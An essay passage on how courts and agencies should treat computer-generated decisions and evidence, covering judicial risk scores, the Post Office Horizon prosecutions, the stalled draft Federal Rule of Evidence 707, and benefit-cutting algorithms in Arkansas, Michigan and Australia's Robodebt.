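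In the early 2000s Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing, where judges have more aims to balance. The state added the score to its sentencing guidelines mainly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just under the cutoff, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to incarceration, with those just over it. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just under the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

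The score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the defendants it recommended for diversion. They shifted jail time from low scorers to high scorers, leaving the total about the same. Reoffending did not reliably fall, and judges appeared to use the score less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

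Virginia's guidelines used a separate score for sex offenders only to authorize longer sentences for high scorers, yet the score led to shorter sentences for sex offenders on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges used low scores as political cover, since a judge could point to the score if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. This third way of using a computer's advice is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

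Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut. Laboratory volunteers also mostly kept their own predictions, changing them in only 7% of cases in one experiment. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less incarceration and reoffending where officials used risk tools, but more than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias.

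Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which found that some judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose files showed aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that a court could learn which of its judges should override the algorithm more often and which should do so less.

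These studies all concern short numerical scores, so courts should be slow to apply their findings to language models. A judge can form her own view of a bail case in minutes and compare it with a score of 4 out of 6. But if a language model gives her a draft ruling with reasons and citations, she has to read the record to check it properly, which is the work the draft was supposed to save her. Automation bias seems much more likely with such drafts, even among judges who readily ignore risk scores.

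### Does a review requirement excuse bad software?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that human oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and claimed that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable. An agency that might have had to prove that its program works can point to the reviewer instead. If something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the reviewer, who can say she relied on the vendor.

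An experiment by Green and Yiling Chen supports the first claim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people who saw an algorithm's forecasts of reoffending predicted better than people who did not, but still considerably worse than the algorithm. In that setting, giving a person the final decision lowers accuracy while making the system look safer.

The federal AI inventory suggests that his second claim is realistic. When agencies removed the high-impact label from systems that only informed a human decision, the person's involvement in effect exempted those systems from safeguards such as testing, whether or not the person caught any errors.

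Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using one for the task at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say in the decision. This would be slow, and an agency might keep a bad manual process running for years while it gathered the evidence. But the requirement would at least stop agencies from treating review as a substitute for testing.

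The best reply to Green is that reviewers do useful things that an error rate doesn't measure, such as providing accountability. If a named caseworker stopped Ruiz's payments, a lawyer can ask her why and a judge can require an answer. Accountability is worth much less if the caseworker had no real control, because she then takes the blame for a program she could not examine.

Reviewers can also find facts specific to a case. The program matched a name to a payroll record but could not read Ruiz's notebook. A caseworker can read it, call the employer and ask whether the Ana Ruiz on the payroll is the same woman.

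Judges also override risk scores out of mercy, and some of the best evidence comes from Virginia. The state's score rated young defendants as high risk because young people reoffend more, but judges still spared many of them incarceration, following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. After the state adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Many of the defendants who were spared did reoffend, so judging overrides by reoffending alone would count their sentences as mistakes, though a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would disagree.

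However, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. Some leniency also doesn't require a reviewer. If Virginia wants to be lenient with young defendants, it can reduce the weight that the score gives to age, and every young defendant will benefit. Reviewers are most needed to consider reasons for leniency that nobody thought of in advance.

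Green's complaint still holds despite this reply. A caseworker's kindness or diligence doesn't show how often the program is wrong, and an agency should have to answer that question separately.

### What makes review more than a signature

A caseworker who must clear 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. That is enough time to reread the payroll record but usually not enough to reach an employer. Reviewing fewer files can help more than hiring more reviewers. The housing agency's program wrongly cut off 500 claimants with shared names. Reviewing all 10,000 of the agency's files at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If caseworkers reviewed only those 500 files, they could spend two hours on each in the same total time, and every override would fix an error. But the agency would first have to test the program to discover that shared names were causing the errors.

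Reviewing a program's decision wastes time if the reviewer has no new information. A caseworker whose screen shows only the payroll record will see $2,600 and agree with the program. It also matters whether she sees the program's answer before forming her own view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who had given their own judgment before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who saw the assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the larger second experiment did not confirm the benefit. Agencies could therefore ask caseworkers to record a view before the program's answer appears, at least when someone could lose a home.

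The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree, in practice as well as on paper. Many offices would naturally ask for a written explanation only when a caseworker overrides the program, which makes agreement the fastest way through a pile of files. Asking for a sentence of reasons either way would remove that incentive. (Legislatures sometimes want the incentive, and Kentucky wrote one into its bail law by making the score's recommendation a default.)

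Finally, the agency should record how often reviewers override the program and what happens afterward. The override rate alone can mislead, because reviewers who agree with the program may have reached the same decision without it. Wisconsin's judges agreed with the score in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they didn't. The agency can measure this difference as the researchers did, by hiding the program's output in a random share of cases.

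To learn whether the overrides are any good, someone has to investigate a sample of them and count how often the program was wrong. If it was wrong in 40% of them, the agency should probably discourage overrides that stop payments and welcome those that restore them. The agency should also investigate some of the decisions that reviewers approved, to find errors they missed.

An easier way to check reviewers is to plant mistakes. Airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice, and a benefits office could slip false matches into the day's files. If it plants 50 and the caseworkers approve 45, they caught one in ten. The judge in Ruiz's case would then have little reason to treat a caseworker's approval as a second opinion.

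## Should a court presume that a computer was working properly?

If a caseworker's approval is weak evidence that a program was right, a court needs another reason to trust the output. It could apply a rebuttable presumption that the computer was working properly. England once had this presumption, replaced it with the opposite rule, and later restored it.

### From stopwatches to section 69

English judges long presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly when people used them. A police officer could report a speedometer reading without calling an engineer as a witness, and a driver who blamed a faulty traffic light had to offer some evidence of the fault. The presumption saved time, but it applied only to kinds of instrument that everybody knew worked more often than not.

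Parliament was warier of computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only if they showed that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any malfunction had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the wording.

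Little proof could be enough to satisfy section 69. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld a shoplifting conviction that depended on a shop's till rolls. A store detective had testified that the tills were working, and the judges held that the section required only a witness familiar with what the computer did, not an expert. In 1997 they accepted a reading from a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong by more than an hour, because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

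That same year the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from mistakes in the data people entered, and that certifying the machine doesn't show that the data was right. It also thought that computers had become too complicated to certify fully, and that people who receive a printout from someone else's computer often can't say how well that computer was running.

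Parliament agreed, and since 2000 the courts have applied the old presumption to computers. In theory, the accused has to do little to challenge it, because once there is evidence that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the software must prove that it was working.

The commission had a good case that section 69 had become a formality, since a store detective's evidence could satisfy it. But it was too confident that errors would be obvious. In 2015 a Post Office branch manager in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, she pressed the key again, and the system recorded the transfer four times. This left her accounts £24,000 short, and nothing about that figure showed that a bug had caused it.

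### The Horizon prosecutions

The system was Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office began installing in 1999. It calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the manager counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally made the manager pay it. Managers who couldn't pay, or who signed accounts showing no shortfall so that they could open the next day, risked a charge of theft or false accounting.

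Prosecutors brought more than 900 such cases between 1999 and 2015, a figure that Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* also gives. The Post Office brought about 700 of them, so it was often the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

The evidence of a bug was in Fujitsu's error logs and the Post Office's records of complaints from other branches. A manager who suspected a bug had to persuade a judge that those records were relevant, which was difficult without already knowing about one. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more disclosure before her trial in 2010. The judge let the trial go ahead, the jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

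Many others never tested the evidence. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. She later told Computer Weekly that the accused should not have to prove that the computer wasn't working.

In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It held that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a definite loss and had, in effect, left the accused to prove there was no loss. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

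The presumption was only partly to blame for the miscarriages of justice. The chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales said it had contributed to them, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. But the Post Office also broke its duty to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. A prosecutor willing to break that duty could probably have satisfied section 69 by finding a Fujitsu employee to swear that the system worked.

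The convictions linked to Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, provide some evidence for this doubt. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. People are still fighting to overturn those convictions. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. Bringing section 69 back, as some reformers want, would therefore not be enough if courts again accepted a routine assurance from the computer's owner.

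### What a reported shortfall proves

Suppose a post office has 10,000 branches. In one year the managers of 100 branches steal, and the software reports a shortfall at all 100. It also reports a false shortfall at 2% of the other 9,900 branches (198). Of the 298 reported shortfalls, 100, or about a third, result from theft.

This software gives the right answer for 9,802 branches out of 10,000, so by the old test for stopwatches it is in working order far more often than not. But court cases come only from the 298 branches with a reported shortfall. If prosecutors charge all 298 managers, the presumption is wrong in about two thirds of the cases.

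The software would have to be much better than 98% accurate for its report alone to support a conviction. For 95% of the reported shortfalls to be thefts, the software could report false shortfalls at only about 5 of the 9,900 honest branches, or one in 2,000.

A shortfall combined with other evidence can be enough to prove theft. Suppose investigators check bank accounts and find unexplained deposits for 60 of the 100 thieves and 6 of the 198 honest managers. Then 91% of the 66 managers with both a shortfall and unexplained deposits are thieves. In the cases where the Court of Appeal quashed convictions in 2021, there was no independent evidence of an actual loss.

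A second shortfall at the same branch adds much less, because the same bug may well strike there again.

A court can't do this arithmetic without the false-shortfall rate, and a manager can't work that rate out from her own branch's accounts. Fujitsu and the Post Office could at least have estimated it. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them, even if one thinks most software is reliable.

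### Speed, and what the government has done

The main argument for the presumption is that courts would slow down without it. The government warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could affect how quickly cases finish, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* says that reform could conceivably become one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

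The worry is reasonable. A drunk driver with no real doubt about the breath test could still demand proof that the machine was working, hoping that the technician would fail to turn up. These disputes would take up court time needed for more serious cases, such as rape trials.

However, much of the work of proving that a program functions properly has to be done only once, and prosecutors can use the results in many cases. If independent engineers had spent 2,000 hours examining Horizon, that would have been little more than two hours for each of the 900 prosecutions. The speed argument is therefore strongest for devices that cause few disputes and weakest for a single program on which hundreds of convictions depend.

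The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on this presumption between January 21 and April 15, 2025. It summed up the current rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and asked how hard the rule is to rebut. It proposed to reform the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, and the ministry counted text messages, digital photographs, breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports as evidence of this kind.

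At the launch, James Arbuthnot, the peer who had been Hamilton's member of Parliament, told Computer Weekly that the government had "got to do more than ask for evidence". Little has happened since. Keir Starmer's government, which opened the review, ended in 2026. In September 2026, nearly 17 months after the deadline, the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The courts have also had problems with their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites the cover-up of a bug in the court service's software that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

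### Between presuming and proving

Several proposals fall between presuming that a computer worked and requiring proof in every case. A group of lawyers and computer scientists suggested in 2020 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first hand over the system's known-bug lists, change records and audit reports. This takes fairly little work, because a well-run system already has those documents. But a party may ignore a duty to disclose, as the Post Office did in the Horizon cases. A court could therefore let a party use the presumption only after it has disclosed the records. A party that kept no bug list would then have to prove that its software worked.

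PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It would sort software into tiers, from rule-based programs through semi-automated ones to complex probabilistic AI. The tiers make sense for deciding what kind of test each program needs, but it would be a mistake to apply less scrutiny to the simplest tier, because Horizon was ordinary rule-based accounting software.

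A third possibility is to certify devices before anyone relies on them, as Britain already does with speed cameras. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a camera's record is evidence of speeding only if the government has approved that type of camera and the police have met the conditions of the approval. To rely on the record without a witness, the prosecution must send the driver a copy at least seven days before the hearing.

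Many fixed cameras also let the driver check the result with simple arithmetic. They measure speed by radar but also take two photographs, half a second apart, of the car against lines painted on the road. If the car moved 11 meters between the photographs, it was traveling at 22 meters per second, or about 49 miles per hour. Branch managers had no similar way to check Horizon, which produced both the evidence against them and most of the records that could have refuted it.

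Type approval doesn't rule out errors, even for speed cameras. In December 2025 National Highways, which runs England's main roads, disclosed that some cameras had wrongly caught drivers since 2021 because of a delay between the cameras and the signs displaying variable speed limits. The cameras could measure a car's speed correctly and still apply the wrong limit. Approval is also harder for software that changes every few weeks, because somebody has to decide which updates require a new test.

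### What Rule 707 would have required

In American federal courts, three rules of evidence govern how much proof a computer's output needs before a jury can see it. A fourth rule on the same question is only a draft.

| Rule | What it covers | What the party offering the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Output of a process or system | Enough for a jury to find that the process gives accurate results |
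| 902(13) | Computer records with a written certificate | Authenticity, without calling a live witness |
| 702 | Expert testimony | That it is more likely than not based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied |
| 707 (draft) | AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, offered without an expert | The same as Rule 702 |

The draft is meant to keep courts from deferring more to a program than to a human expert who gives the same opinion. Suppose an officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury that it matched the photograph to the defendant. If a human specialist had compared the faces, the prosecution would have to show under Rule 702 that the specialist's method was reliable. But the officer only ran the program and has no opinion of her own, so it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, and a weaker showing under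 Rule 901(b)(9) might be enough.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how the committee, chaired by the federal judge Jesse Furman, tried to fix this. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Under the revised draft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side fair notice.

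Under the committee's draft note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone tested the system in similar conditions, and whether someone can reproduce its output. They should also consider whether researchers independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has received about as much information as a human expert would have to disclose. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can explain how the developer trained the system and show that it rarely errs.

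Even after all this, a jury can't watch a program being cross-examined. The note therefore suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, which is nearly the reverse of the English presumption.

### Instruments and inferences

The version of Rule 707 published in 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence but exempted "simple scientific instruments". Commenters called the first phrase too broad and the second too vague. The revision drops both phrases and applies to "artificial intelligence".

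The distinction the committee sought is real. A thermometer responds to one physical quantity, and anyone can test it in ice water. If it passes, it will almost certainly read a patient's temperature correctly. A facial recognition program picks the most likely match from a collection of photographs. Its error rate depends on the lighting, the size of the collection and how closely the suspect resembles the people in its training data, so a test on passport photographs doesn't show how accurately it will match a blurred image from a gas station at night.

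A single product can both copy data and draw inferences from it. Police use software from the company Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a plain copy may not need an expert. But if an AI tool then analyzes the copy to infer relationships among the people in it, she argued, the result is an opinion and needs the same scrutiny as an expert's. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, agreed and warned that a judge today could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness, without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

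The same distinction applies in Ana Ruiz's case. The payroll entry of $2,600 is a record, and the computer that produced it may have worked perfectly, but the claim that the entry belongs to her is an inference from a shared name.

Horizon doesn't fit this scheme well. It was complex, but it mostly recorded transactions and added them up. The revised Rule 707 would probably not cover a program like that, because it defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The English ministry's line does cover Horizon, but it doesn't suit breathalysers, many of which do more than record, since they calculate the alcohol level from the way breath absorbs infrared light. The better reason to trust a breathalyser is that somebody has approved the model and checks the device against a known sample, and a rule could require that directly.

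### Why the rule stalled

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline in February 2026. Three supported Rule 707 as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Some opponents thought the rule did too little. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department argued that judges can already demand an expert when they need one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes a letter in which the department predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist".

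Others feared that the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Setting out how to admit AI output without an expert might suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. Above the Law reported that plaintiffs' class-action lawyers and companies' in-house counsel, who rarely agree, both objected to the rule at a hearing in January.

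The revised draft addresses much of that fear by ordinarily requiring an expert to establish reliability. But once the judge has admitted the output, a party could still present it at trial without an expert. The committee considered a stricter version that also required an expert at trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine. That would have made Rule 707 nearly the same as Rule 702. The committee's members preferred the middle version, partly because better validation tests may make experts less necessary.

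Support for the proposed rule included the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, which stressed that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem exists. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing AI evidence without experts, and the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that the problem was current, especially in criminal cases.

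Both accounts could be true. The witness searched only for generative AI, and most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, which rarely produce a written ruling on the evidence. A search of English case law in 2005 would have found little about bugs in Horizon, though courts had been convicting branch managers for years. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nothing is going wrong.

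On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance Rule 707 and put off any new round of public comment, so the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, had no recommendation on the rule to vote on when it met on June 3 and 4. The drafters planned to question AI experts and trial lawyers at a mini-conference in October. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the event was to consider whether the country needed the rule at all.

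The conference was also to take up a companion draft, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents passed off as real. A party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make that initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable, which is much the same difficulty that Horizon's victims faced. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that there may be other clues, such as which device the file came from. Such challenges have been rare so far. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced one.

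By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and trouble defining AI. Even if they revive it, the wait will be long, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years. Ontario has been moving faster. Its rules committee expected to have the text of its own rules on AI evidence and deepfakes in November, according to Wilbur (2026), *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

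One advantage of waiting is that a rule written around the AI of 2025 could already be out of date. But judges don't need a new rule to ask for an error rate or a bug list, and they can give the evidence less weight if nobody supplies one. That matters particularly to Ruiz, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't bind agency hearings like hers. The hearing judge has to decide how much the match proves, and a court may later have to decide how closely to review that decision.

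## How closely should courts review a government decision made by a computer?

How much a court defers to an agency depends partly on whether it trusts that the agency knew what it was doing. Governments in Arkansas, Michigan and Australia let software cut people's benefits or demand money back. They wronged several hundred thousand people before lawsuits stopped them.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

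Arkansas pays for home care for physically disabled people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016 a nurse interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of care the person would get each week, up to 56. The state then started using an algorithm instead, licensed from a nonprofit called InterRAI, that sorted people into 23 categories, each with a set number of hours. Officials expected the algorithm to cost less than nurses and to be impartial.

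*The Automated Administrative State*, by the law professors Calo and Citron (2021), describes some of the results. The algorithm cut one amputee's care on the ground that he had no foot problems. It gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours of care as a person with quadriplegia alone. The people who sued had lost 43% of their hours on average, and some severely disabled people were left alone for hours without access to food, medicine or a toilet. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, estimated that about 47% of the people in the program were worse off.

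State officials could not say how the algorithm worked. De Liban found its faults by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help. At a federal trial in 2016 he asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to work out one plaintiff's category by hand. Fries found that the state's system had assigned the wrong category, and the state's lawyer admitted the mistake. Fries agreed that there were probably other mistakes but offered no method for finding them.

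The federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them. The state carried on, so De Liban sued again in state court, in *Ledgerwood*. This time he won because Arkansas had not told the public, when it adopted its new rules, that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm. The agency tried to bring it back with an emergency rule, which the judge blocked as "deliberate and calculated disobedience".

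None of these rulings decided how many hours of care anyone needed. Their grounds alone would have let Arkansas keep cutting care with the same formula, as long as it announced and explained the formula first.

### Michigan's warrants and fraud findings

Federal law bars people who are fleeing a felony charge from receiving food assistance. Michigan enforced this by comparing its list of recipients with a police list of outstanding warrants and cutting off anyone who matched. According to Calo and Citron, more than 20,000 people wrongly lost food assistance. One of them, a disabled man named Walter Barry, matched because somebody else had used his identity.

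In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled against the state. An outstanding warrant doesn't show that a person is fleeing, so even perfectly matching people to warrants could not establish what the law required. The state's notices also told people too little to contest the decision, which violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Michigan's unemployment agency had a separate and worse problem. In October 2013 it switched on MiDAS, a system that had cost nearly $45 million and was supposed to let the agency cut 400 jobs, a third of its staff. MiDAS looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers reported. It also spread a claimant's income evenly over each quarter.

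Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. MiDAS would divide $6,500 by 13, assign him $500 of income for every week, and generate an accusation that he had hidden $4,000. It then posted accused claimants' notices on a website that many of them never checked, added a 400% penalty, and started the seizure of wages and tax refunds. In MiDAS's first year, the agency's income from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million.

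MiDAS accused between 34,000 and 50,000 people of fraud in two years. Claimants brought a class action in April 2015, and five months later the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. A review of the old cases, finished in August 2017, reversed 64% of the findings. Calo and Citron also cite estimates that 90% or more were wrong. The figures seem to differ because they count different cases. The agency found no fraud in about 93% of the cases that MiDAS had decided alone, and in about 44% of those that also involved an employee. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't prove that they caught many errors, and being wrong 44% of the time is a poor record for human review.

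In 2022 Michigan's supreme court held that the victims could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

### Robodebt

Australia used much the same arithmetic on a far larger scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government divided a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with what she had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, she had to show that she owed nothing, sometimes with pay slips that were years old. In 2021 Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a settlement with the victims, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

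From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals and could overturn these debts, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the government didn't appeal and kept the scheme running. The tribunal didn't publish rulings of that kind, so people who later received demands usually didn't know about them. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, and it stopped relying on averages alone.

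Robodebt's method was easy to understand. It divided a person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began.

### What the courts objected to

Judges in these cases ruled mostly on notice, explanation and legal authority. They seldom had to say how often a system may be wrong, and there is little law on that question. Houston's school district used a vendor's program to rate teachers by their students' test scores, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge held that the secrecy of the method denied the teachers due process, because they could not check their ratings. But he threw out a separate claim that the program was too crude to use. The constitutional test for that claim only requires government to be rational, and he thought a program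 that was right a little over half the time could pass it.

An Idaho judge took accuracy more seriously in 2016. Idaho's health agency had built a tool to set care budgets for disabled people. More than 18% of the records used to build it contained incomplete or unbelievable information, and the agency adopted it knowing that up to 15% of recipients would get too little. The judge held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. He told the agency to test the tool regularly and to set up a robust appeals process for the "inevitable errors".

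### Deference without expertise

Calo and Citron conclude from cases like these that an agency gives up the qualities that justify its power, and courts' deference to it, when it hands its decisions to software it can't explain or adjust. Congress might then just as well hire the software company itself. The Constitution gives the power to legislate to Congress, but courts let Congress pass much of it to agencies because the modern world is too complicated for a legislature to manage. Agencies can build expertise, respond to changing conditions and treat unusual cases as unusual, and courts defer to their decisions for much the same reasons.

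Agencies have provided a good deal of evidence for this in court. For example, when lawyers questioned the Idaho employees who built the budget tool, each said somebody else was responsible for the part in question, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle".

Calo and Citron admit that lawsuits expose the worst systems, though they suspect many others escape notice. Most of their examples come from the states. Officials could also, in theory, learn how their systems work. Calo and Citron still want agencies to adopt automation, but only where it adds to the agencies' expertise and flexibility.

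Their argument fits Arkansas better than Australia, where the officials behind Robodebt understood their formula but lacked legal authority to use it as proof. Even where the argument fits, it is limited. If Michigan's unemployment agency didn't understand MiDAS, a court has good reason to stop deferring to the agency's fraud findings, but only weak reason to doubt the rest of its work.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that programmers change the law, usually by accident, when they translate it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, applied more than 900 rules that the public had never had a chance to comment on. One ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid using income limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars.

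Citron wrote that, under the precedents of the time, courts should give no deference to rules that programmers had written into code. Courts gave strong deference only to rules that an agency had made through a proper procedure. Weaker deference depended on how persuasive the agency's reasoning was, and programmers rarely write down why they coded a rule as they did. An agency may not make up for this by giving reasons after someone sues.

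In practice, she thought, coded rules got more deference than any others, because judges could not see them and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. Even a hearing officer with full power to decide a case afresh may lack the facts to do so. If Ana Ruiz told a caseworker about her cash earnings and he entered "undeclared income", the system would record his conclusion but not what she said.

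*Loper Bright* bars courts from deferring to an interpretation of a federal statute built into a computer program, but that doesn't help if the court never learns that the program contains an interpretation.

### The case that software suits administrative law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that existing law can handle government decisions made by computers and that good software may serve the law's aims better than officials do. The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* sets out the argument he made with David Lehr in 2017.

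When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A machine-learning system can't run until a person has given it a mathematically precise goal, called an objective function. Coglianese and Lehr therefore think such a system will always meet the requirement. Courts also dislike handing public power to private people, mainly because those people may act in their own interest, but software has no private interests to pursue.

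Due process poses little difficulty for government decisions made by computer either. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far a given procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. Software that makes fewer errors at lower cost does well on the last two factors and does not affect the first.

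*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can meet the legal requirement to give reasons by explaining its algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) compares this to using a thermometer. An official who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer was accurate, but nobody expects her to explain how it works. To show that an algorithm is accurate, an agency could run it alongside officials on randomly chosen cases and have a panel of experts examine the cases where the two disagreed. The Supreme Court told judges in 1983 to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and Coglianese doubts that judges will defer less as the science gets harder.

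He also compares the software with the judges it would replace. Among the 15 busiest judges in one Social Security office, one granted fewer than 10% of disability claims and another more than 90%. They were applying the same statute, but an applicant's chances depended heavily on the judge. A program that applied the statute to everyone as Congress wrote it would follow Congress's instructions more closely than those judges did.

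Calo and Citron reply that an objective function does not bear "the slightest resemblance" to an intelligible principle. The difference is clearest in Arkansas. A nurse told to give disabled people the care they need can look at an amputee and see that he needs more help, even though the instruction is vague. Matching each person to the category that best predicts the cost of care is an exact instruction, but it leaves out whatever nobody thought to measure. Calo and Citron also accuse Coglianese and Lehr of confusing a legal test with the reasons behind it. Courts ask for an intelligible principle on the assumption that an expert will apply it, so meeting the test proves little when a computer replaces the expert.

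They are right about the objective function. MiDAS's rule was absurd, even though MiDAS had no private interests and applied the rule the same way every time. But Coglianese would not have deferred to MiDAS, because his argument covers only systems that an agency has tested, and Michigan made no effort to check MiDAS's findings. Arkansas and Australia would also have lost by his standards.

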